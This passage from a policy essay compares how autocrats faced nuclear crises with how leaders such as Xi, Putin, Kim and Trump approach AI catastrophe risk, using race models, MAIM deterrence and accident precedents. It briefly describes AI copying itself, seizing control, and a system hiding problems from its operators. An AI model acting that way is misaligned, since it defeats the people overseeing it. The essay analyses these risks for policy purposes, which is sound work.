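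Xi's statements about AI are hard to interpret, as Mao's about nuclear war were, although Xi sounds responsible and Mao made light of the danger. China's best models are some months behind the American ones, so rules that slowed the leading country would help China. Sounding careful also appeals to developing countries, to which Xi offered 5,000 places on AI training programmes in the same speech. The Politburo session is slightly better evidence, because Xi was instructing his own officials, although he knew that state media would publish a summary.

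Xi's words may matter even if he does not mean much by them. Chinese officials study his phrases closely, and Zhao's account of the missile force suggests that they often go further than he asks. If he keeps saying "human control", some officials will write rules about it.

### Loss of control in Chinese rules

In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, included preventing loss of control among its principles. It recommended that people keep the final say over important decisions and be able to stop a system in an emergency.

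However, the framework is only guidance. It sets no penalties and no level of capability at which a company must stop training a model. China's binding rules are mostly about other dangers. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots before offering them to the public and show that the chatbots' answers respect "core socialist values". Regulators can therefore block a model that might criticise the party, but they are not publicly known to have blocked one because people might lose control of it. The registration rules show that Xi's government is willing to slow AI down when it sees a threat to its own power.

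Meanwhile, Xi is pushing the country to use AI almost everywhere. In the Shanghai speech he called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and compared it to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". An August 2025 government plan called for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. On the day he talked to Trump about human control, Xi told other Pacific leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI" (Xi 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*).

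Xi could consistently want both AI in every hospital and strict control of the most powerful models. But he has not said which aim he would sacrifice if the two conflicted. Officials have dates and percentages to meet for adoption but no comparable targets for preventing a catastrophe, so they can probably guess that he would put adoption first.

### Nuclear launch and the talks with Washington

On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific thing Xi has agreed to about AI and mass death. He gave up little by agreeing, because nobody had suggested that he planned to hand the decision to a computer. The agreement does not provide for inspections or define control. An officer with five minutes to check a computer's warning of an attack might formally be in control but hardly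 able to disagree with the computer.

American and Chinese officials had held one round of AI talks in Geneva that May, and Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. The next step came in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

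In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to hold another round of AI talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Yet the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

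The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as also wanting the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

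Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that there should be at least minimum guardrails for AI, but admitted that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xinhua reported that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, but did not mention an agreement on guardrails. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the friction this caused.

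One advantage of the AI incident channel is that it may exist before the two governments need it in an emergency as serious as the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, only after that crisis had shown how slowly their leaders' messages travelled.

### Putin and Kim

Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". People often quote this line, but in the same talk he also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict and that he did not want any country to monopolize it.

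Putin's most direct comment on catastrophe came in February 2024, when the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him about AI. Putin said that research into AI or genetics could not be stopped, just as gunpowder could not be stopped in the past. But he expected countries to negotiate rules when they felt a threat to humanity as a whole, as the nuclear powers had done when they understood that careless use of their weapons could destroy everyone. So he accepts that AI could pose such a threat, but expects governments to act only once they feel threatened. The question came near the end of a long interview, and he may not have thought much about it before or since.

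Putin has spoken more often about foreign AI. In November 2023 he complained that Western models were biased against Russian culture, and two years later he said Russia could not let itself depend on foreign systems. He has also ordered military uses of AI. In June 2025 he called for the armed forces to quickly set up a separate drone branch, and he wanted more AI in new weapons. That October he announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

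Kim's only known interest in AI is practical. State media reported in March 2025 that he had watched tests of attack drones that used AI, and had said that drones and AI should be the top priority in modernising the armed forces. In September he inspected more drones and again told officials to develop AI for them quickly. Outsiders do not know whether he has considered that people might lose control of AI, or whether anyone has briefed him on it. They also do not know whether the "automatic" strike in his 2022 nuclear law involves AI. The law does not mention AI, and a strike planned in advance would not need it.

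Both governments have opposed international efforts to limit autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human orders. Russia, North Korea and Belarus cast the only votes against a UN resolution on the subject in December 2024. The United States voted for that resolution but against a similar one in November 2025, so such opposition is not limited to autocracies.

### The claim that autocrats will not trust machines

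A ruler who won't share power with his colleagues may also refuse to share it with a machine. If so, autocrats might be more careful than elected leaders about letting AI make important decisions. Xi's talk of human control and the Lima agreement both fit this idea.

But the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, two years before Xi agreed to it. Whether to launch nuclear weapons is also the decision that any leader, elected or not, is most likely to keep for himself. His refusal to delegate it is weak evidence of whether he would let AI choose targets for drones, watch his officials or run his censorship.

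Distrust of subordinates can also make automation more attractive. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that states worried about losing their nuclear forces in a first strike may be more tempted to automate them. A personalist ruler has another reason to automate, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A dictator who remembers this might prefer drones to soldiers. Kim fears both an American strike and his own generals, so he has more reason than most leaders to want a weapon that will fire without anyone's consent.

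In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet designers considered making Perimeter, a backup nuclear launch system, fully automatic, but by most accounts the leadership chose to keep officers in the launch process. This is some evidence that an autocracy can refuse to automate nuclear launch even when it fears a surprise attack. But the Soviet leadership was collective at the time, so a ruler like Kim might decide differently.

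China also has a less political reason for caution. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that many Chinese defence experts doubted that AI systems were reliable enough for war. If these doubts are why the armed forces hold back, they will hold back less as the systems improve, whatever Xi thinks about sharing power.

The best evidence against the claim would be an autocrat who let a system fire lethal weapons without a person approving each attack, while comparable democracies refused to. An autocrat who let AI decide whom to promote or arrest would also count against it. The best evidence for it would be a ruler who gave up a real military advantage to keep people in charge, but nobody has found a clear example.

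A ruler might also hand over decisions without noticing, if he signs every order himself but AI writes the intelligence reports and ranks the options. Several of the leaders described earlier got bad information because their officials were afraid of them, and a ruler in that position could welcome a machine's advice. On present evidence, the claim is reasonable for the order to launch nuclear weapons, but it is a guess for almost all other decisions.

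### Trump's "hoax"

Trump, an elected leader, made light of AI catastrophe more openly than any other leader in 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Less than two weeks later his government agreed to the incident channel with China, though he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

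Trump then changed his tone. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", and in early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he described the agreement with Xi on minimum guardrails, but the same day he told foreign leaders that he opposed strong regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this opposition with Xi's call for human control.

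President Trump has been more dismissive about the dangers of AI than either Xi or Putin, so dismissiveness is not unique to autocrats. One likely reason is that the United States is ahead in AI, so Trump has more to lose from limits on it and Xi has more to gain. If China took the lead, the two might well swap positions.

The pressures of elected office may have contributed to Trump's shift, though nobody can prove it. Prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks before the September summit, and he faced midterm elections in November, which his party lost. People could at least argue with him publicly. If Xi had called the danger a hoax, far fewer people in China could have told him he was wrong. But Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, can also talk as if safety depended on particular leaders staying in power. In Shenzhen he told Xi, speaking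 of relations in general, that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

### What restraint has cost them

A leader who took AI catastrophe seriously might make sacrifices to reduce the risk, such as delaying a powerful model, limiting how large a model companies could train, letting foreigners inspect a laboratory, or admitting to a dangerous accident. Xi has given speeches and his officials have published guidelines, but there is no public record of him taking any of these steps because he feared a catastrophe.

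Xi's government accepts slower AI progress for reasons other than safety. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, apparently to make them use Chinese ones. Xi was willing to accept slower progress to gain independence from the United States, so a lack of similar sacrifices for safety probably reflects his priorities.

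Putin and Kim have had fewer chances to show restraint of this kind, since neither rules a country that builds the most advanced models. Their most relevant choices are about weapons, where they have mostly asked for more AI.

Some restraint on AI could be secret. A Chinese official could have stopped a training run, and foreigners might never hear of it. Khrushchev also hid the start of his retreat over Cuba. But secret restraint would not reassure the United States, which would keep racing in response to what it could see China doing.

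The incident channel may provide the first real test. If a Chinese AI system did something dangerous, using the channel properly would require Xi to tell the United States, which would embarrass him and might reveal what the system could do. China had similar reasons for silence in January 2020, when it was slow to share information about Covid-19. An American president would also be reluctant to report an American incident to China.

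## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds and fails

Writers on AI policy often compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international agreements or domestic safety rules, and none of these categories is about how one ruler weighs a catastrophe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main reference point, though it grants that no analogy is perfect. One of its reasons is that people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the comparison convenient but not necessarily a good basis for forecasts.

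### From nuclear crises to AI in four claims

A hopeful argument from the record of Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims goes like this:

1. These rulers took risks but always stopped short of nuclear war.
2. They stopped because they feared what it would do to them.
3. An AI catastrophe resembles nuclear war in the ways that made them afraid and allowed them to stop.
4. Today's autocrats will reason as they did.

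If autocrats stepped back from nuclear war in time, they should also step back from an AI catastrophe. Pessimists use the same record to argue that the successors of leaders who gambled with hundreds of millions of lives will gamble with AI. Both arguments assume that the two dangers are alike.

None of these rulers started a nuclear war, but a few crises that ended without one cannot show that the risk was low. Fear explains some of their restraint, most clearly Khrushchev's over Cuba. But Kennedy held back too, and outsiders can only guess what frightened the Kims. Xi, Putin and Kim Jong Un may not reason as earlier rulers did. They know how the Cold War crises ended, and may have concluded either that brinkmanship nearly killed everyone or that it usually ends safely.

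The most doubtful claim is that the dangers are similar.

| | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible beforehand? | Yes, since Hiroshima | Only in forecasts and smaller incidents |
| Does one order trigger it? | Usually | Perhaps for deliberate misuse, probably not for loss of control |
| Can the ruler stop in time? | Often, until the launch | Unclear |
| Who bears the loss? | Both sides, including the ruler | Everyone if people lose control; mainly other people in many accidents |
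| What does he gain by going ahead? | Concessions from a threat, almost nothing from a war | Wealth, weapons and control at home |
| Do experts agree on the risk? | Largely on the effects, less on the odds | On neither |

Khrushchev reportedly lost sleep after a briefing on weapons that had already destroyed two cities. No adviser can brief Xi on comparable destruction by AI. Hatz found that several scholars contrast the lack of agreement about AI risks with the world's reaction to Hiroshima. But knowing about the harm is not enough to make a ruler afraid. Mao also knew about Hiroshima, and he still said that mankind could bear to lose half its members.

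The months before the first nuclear test in July 1945 may be a closer parallel, because the danger was still theoretical. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recount in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of no more than about three in a million, and that calculations put the risk below that. They want governments to be about as strict with AI, but fear that officials will accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Compton's colleagues could also calculate their risk from known physics, while nobody can yet calculate the risk from AI.

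Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a nuclear strike is a discrete event, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous by degrees. Engineers add computing power, managers let the system run with less supervision, and ministries connect it to more of their work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control in this way without anyone ordering it. Many of these decisions happen inside private companies, so a ruler who insists on approving every missile launch might never hear about a crucial decision on AI.

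Perhaps the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a ruler can get most of the value of nuclear weapons for decades without using any, but gets very little from an AI system he never runs. Khrushchev expected to gain nothing from nuclear war, so once he believed one was close, the choice was easy. An AI project that might bring growth, better weapons and closer surveillance might also go badly wrong.

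Experts would also be less help to a ruler in judging the danger of AI than they were with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev had Kurchatov's warning about hydrogen bombs, and few informed people thought that a nuclear war would be harmless. But a ruler who wants to hear that fears about AI are exaggerated can find distinguished scientists who say so.

### Why Khrushchev's retreat may not carry over

Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles six days after Kennedy's speech. It helped that Kennedy had said publicly and clearly what he had found in Cuba and what he would do about it. Khrushchev's own side had kept him much less well informed, and apparently nobody passed on to him what Statsenko had reported about the palm trees. If an AI project in an autocracy went wrong, the ruler might depend entirely on his own officials for the news, and a system acting against its operators might hide the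 problem from the officials too.

He might also have less time. Estimates differ on how long an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, would take to produce something overwhelmingly powerful. David Abecassis, a critic of Hendrycks and colleagues, suggests days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put it at months to years. The longer estimate would give a ruler far more time than Khrushchev had, while the shorter one would give him roughly the same amount, some of which he would have to spend noticing the problem and deciding whether to believe it.

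Khrushchev could also bring his missiles home, because they were large objects in known places. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has no direct nuclear parallel. Once the weights are released, anyone can copy them, and no government could be sure of collecting every copy. But some AI dangers would be easier to reverse than the Cuban operation. Engineers who found something alarming in a model before releasing it could shut it down in an afternoon.

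Accepting the consequences of backing down might be the harder part. When Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, he lost prestige and a quick way to narrow the American nuclear lead, but he kept his deterrent and got concessions from Kennedy. A ruler who stopped an AI project while his rival continued might fall permanently behind, and a system that was already out of control would have no obvious reason to bargain with him.

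### A rule for going ahead

To see the effect of these differences, suppose that a ruler goes ahead with a risky AI project when his expected benefit, *B*, is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of disaster and *L* is his own loss if it happens. The highest chance of disaster he will accept is then *B* divided by *L*. The numbers below are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters.

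| What the ruler believes | *B* | *L* | Highest risk he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would be useful, and a disaster would hurt him badly | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Losing the race would also cost him his power | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| AI also threatens his own control | 30 | 300 | 10% |

The same ruler triples the risk he will take when he starts to fear losing the race, and returns to his original caution when he starts to fear the technology, even though his country's political system has not changed. An elected president with the same beliefs would accept the same risks, so we cannot predict from regime type alone whether a leader will favor risk or caution.

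Regime type can still affect the numbers. *L* is the ruler's own loss, so the rule doesn't require him to count other people's deaths. If he thinks a vaccine and a bunker would save him from an engineered disease, his *L* may be small even if millions would die. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the possibility that some leaders would choose a war because it benefited them personally while they used AI to secure their power. Hein Goemans's point about leaders who expect their colleagues to remove them also applies, because such a leader has less left to lose. With *B* at 30 and *L* at only 60, he would accept a 50 percent risk.

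Bad information can matter as much as bad motives. In the table's last row, the ruler should refuse a 20 percent risk, because 20 percent of 300 is 60, twice the benefit. If frightened officials tell him the risk is 5 percent, he will go ahead, which is a mistake by his own standards.

### When a rival may cause the disaster anyway

The rule assumes that there will be no disaster if the ruler holds back. But a rival might build the same dangerous system, in which case the ruler should count only the risk he adds. If *q* is the chance of disaster when he holds back, he goes ahead when *B* is greater than (*p* − *q*) × *L*. Suppose *B* is 30, *L* is 300 and *p* is 20 percent. If his rival poses no risk, going ahead carries an expected loss of 60, so he holds back. If the rival would create a 15 percent risk without him, he adds only 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 15, so he goes ahead.

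Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the extreme case, in which the risk is the same whoever deploys the system. Let π be the chance the system is safe, *V* the prize for the winner, *I* the cost of building it and *D* the loss everyone suffers in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, he expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the loser expects −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so a ruler comparing winning with losing races whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

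In a nuclear standoff, a side that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is zero. A first strike then makes sense only if π*V* is greater than *I* + (1 − π)*D*, where π now means the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If π is 0.9, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize *V* has to exceed about 12 to justify a nuclear strike but only about 1.1 to justify deploying the AI. If *D* rises to 1,000, the nuclear figure rises to about 112 and the AI figure does not change. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore helps deter a nuclear strike but does not deter deployment in Tan's race.

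Tan also argues that "warning shots", meaning smaller AI disasters, will not slow the race. His formula only partly supports this. If an accident convinced both rulers that π was 0.45 rather than 0.9, the prize needed to justify deployment would double. But with a prize of 100 they would still race at any π above 0.01, so Tan is right if the winner gains almost everything.

Racing looks even better to a ruler who thinks his rival is more careless than he is. Then *q* is larger than *p*, and the worse he expects the disaster to be, the more reason he has to win the race. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". His examples are the heads of American AI companies rather than autocrats, but Xi or an American president could easily reason the same way.

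All of this depends on the rival racing whatever the other side does. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two sides choose before the race starts. Mutual restraint can be stable in that model if a disaster would do more harm than the first mover would gain. The conclusion of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is also more hopeful, because in its model a winner who raced is more likely to cause a disaster than one who was careful. The payoffs are 1 for winning safely, 1 − *W* for losing safely and −*C* for losing control, and the model assumes that a winner who raced avoids disaster 85 percent of the time.

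Suppose a ruler could either win by racing or let a perfectly careful rival win. On those figures, he should let the rival win if *W* is less than 0.15 × (1 + *C*). If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, he should accept defeat as long as he would lose less than 60 percent of the prize. If he would lose all of it, as a dictator might expect, losing control has to be nearly six times as bad as winning is good for him to accept defeat.

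*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as equally bad as destruction by AI, but admits that this is unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans. The assumption may be more realistic for a personal ruler, for whom defeat can mean death. Rebels killed Gaddafi, and Iraq hanged Saddam after the Americans overthrew him. A ruler who remembers this has a good reason to sign an agreement that stops both sides, because racing could end in defeat. But if he thinks the other side will cheat, his fear of defeat is a reason to race.

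### Leaders who do not want to die

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone, including whoever built it. Its online supplement *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who understood this would sign a treaty against building superintelligence "out of fear for their own lives", and points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. On this view, the rule's *p* is close to 100 percent and no benefit could make up for it.

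Their argument is strong if rulers share their estimate of the risk. They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Khrushchev gave the Presidium almost exactly those odds over Berlin in 1961 and thought the risk worth taking. So the record supports this concession at least as well as it supports their hope that states will hold back.

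Rulers may not come to share the estimate. A reply in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. A ruler can reject a treaty without settling any of these questions if he prefers the experts who make the risk sound small.

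Yudkowsky and Soares would use force if necessary to enforce the ban, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objects that this could itself start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make their intentions very clear so that nobody miscalculates. But attacking a data centre in China or the United States would be far more dangerous than striking Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to fire back.

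### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on great powers fearing each other, not on rulers fearing AI itself. If only one country had superintelligence, it could dominate the others or lose control of the AI. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds, beginning with cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

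MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on attacking before a rival finishes building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this, and say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state which gives in loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its computers, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

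Delaney assumes the United States is in the lead and estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he puts the chance of China delaying the American project by at least six months at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war also at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. One of his doubts is whether Beijing would see the danger in time, since many influential people in China are sceptical that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI.

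The nuclear record has better precedents for MAIM than the Cuban missile crisis. After the Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might strike China's nuclear sites, Mao agreed to border talks but kept his bombs, and China put its missiles on alert. After the United States planned to bomb Yongbyon in 1994, North Korea froze its programme but tested a bomb twelve years later. At best, the threats gained time, and in 1969 they also made an accidental war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar danger if AI projects become so hard to hack that rivals can threaten them only with missiles.

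### Chernobyl and the famine

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), look for precedents in accidents rather than crises. They point out that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at a power station. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 because of a flawed design and operators' mistakes, and released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody ordered the explosion or meant to threaten anyone, so it resembles many AI dangers more closely than the Cuban missile crisis does.

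Drexel and Kelley argue that authoritarian governments turn accidents into disasters because officials hide bad news to protect their careers. Their Chinese examples include the SARS outbreak of 2002, which the government covered up for about four months, and the first weeks of Covid-19, when seven million people left Wuhan before Beijing acknowledged that the virus spread between humans. Chernobyl fits this pattern because Soviet officials had learned from an accident near Leningrad in 1975 that Chernobyl's type of reactor could become unstable, but did not properly warn the operators elsewhere. Moscow did not announce the disaster until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout.

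But Drexel and Kelley chose these cases because authoritarian governments handled them badly, so the cases cannot show how often such governments fail compared with others. Japan is a democracy, yet the company that ran the Fukushima power station failed to act on warnings about tsunamis before the 2011 disaster. Drexel and Kelley also say that the United States faces a high risk of damaging AI failures because it leads the field. The Soviet Union had a working Politburo in 1986, so Chernobyl is evidence about secrecy and fear of superiors, which personalist rule may make worse but which can also occur without it.

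Their description of China as unworried about AI is also out of date. The Carnegie Endowment reported in August 2024 that Chinese experts and institutions had considerably changed how they discussed AI safety over the previous two years, and by June 2025 it was studying a new Chinese AI safety institute. This change makes it more likely that somebody in China would recognise a dangerous result, but it is weaker evidence of whether that person would dare to report it.

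The other precedent they use, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, involved Mao directly. In the autumn of 1958, while he was forbidding his gunners to fire at American ships, he was also driving peasants into communes and demanding impossible amounts of steel. Officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, who had commanded Chinese forces in Korea, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao had been slowing the campaign down, but he now dismissed Peng as defence minister and sped it up again, and the famine became much worse.

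Within the same few months, Mao was careful about war with the United States and reckless about famine, so his character and power cannot explain the difference. American bombers could have destroyed his government within days. The famine killed peasants slowly and far from Beijing, and he lost little more than some control over daily administration. He also believed in the Great Leap Forward, but had no such attachment to fighting the US Navy. Xi might be as cautious as Mao was at Jinmen if an AI system threatened his own rule, but a system that brought growth while harming people he seldom heard from would be more like the famine.
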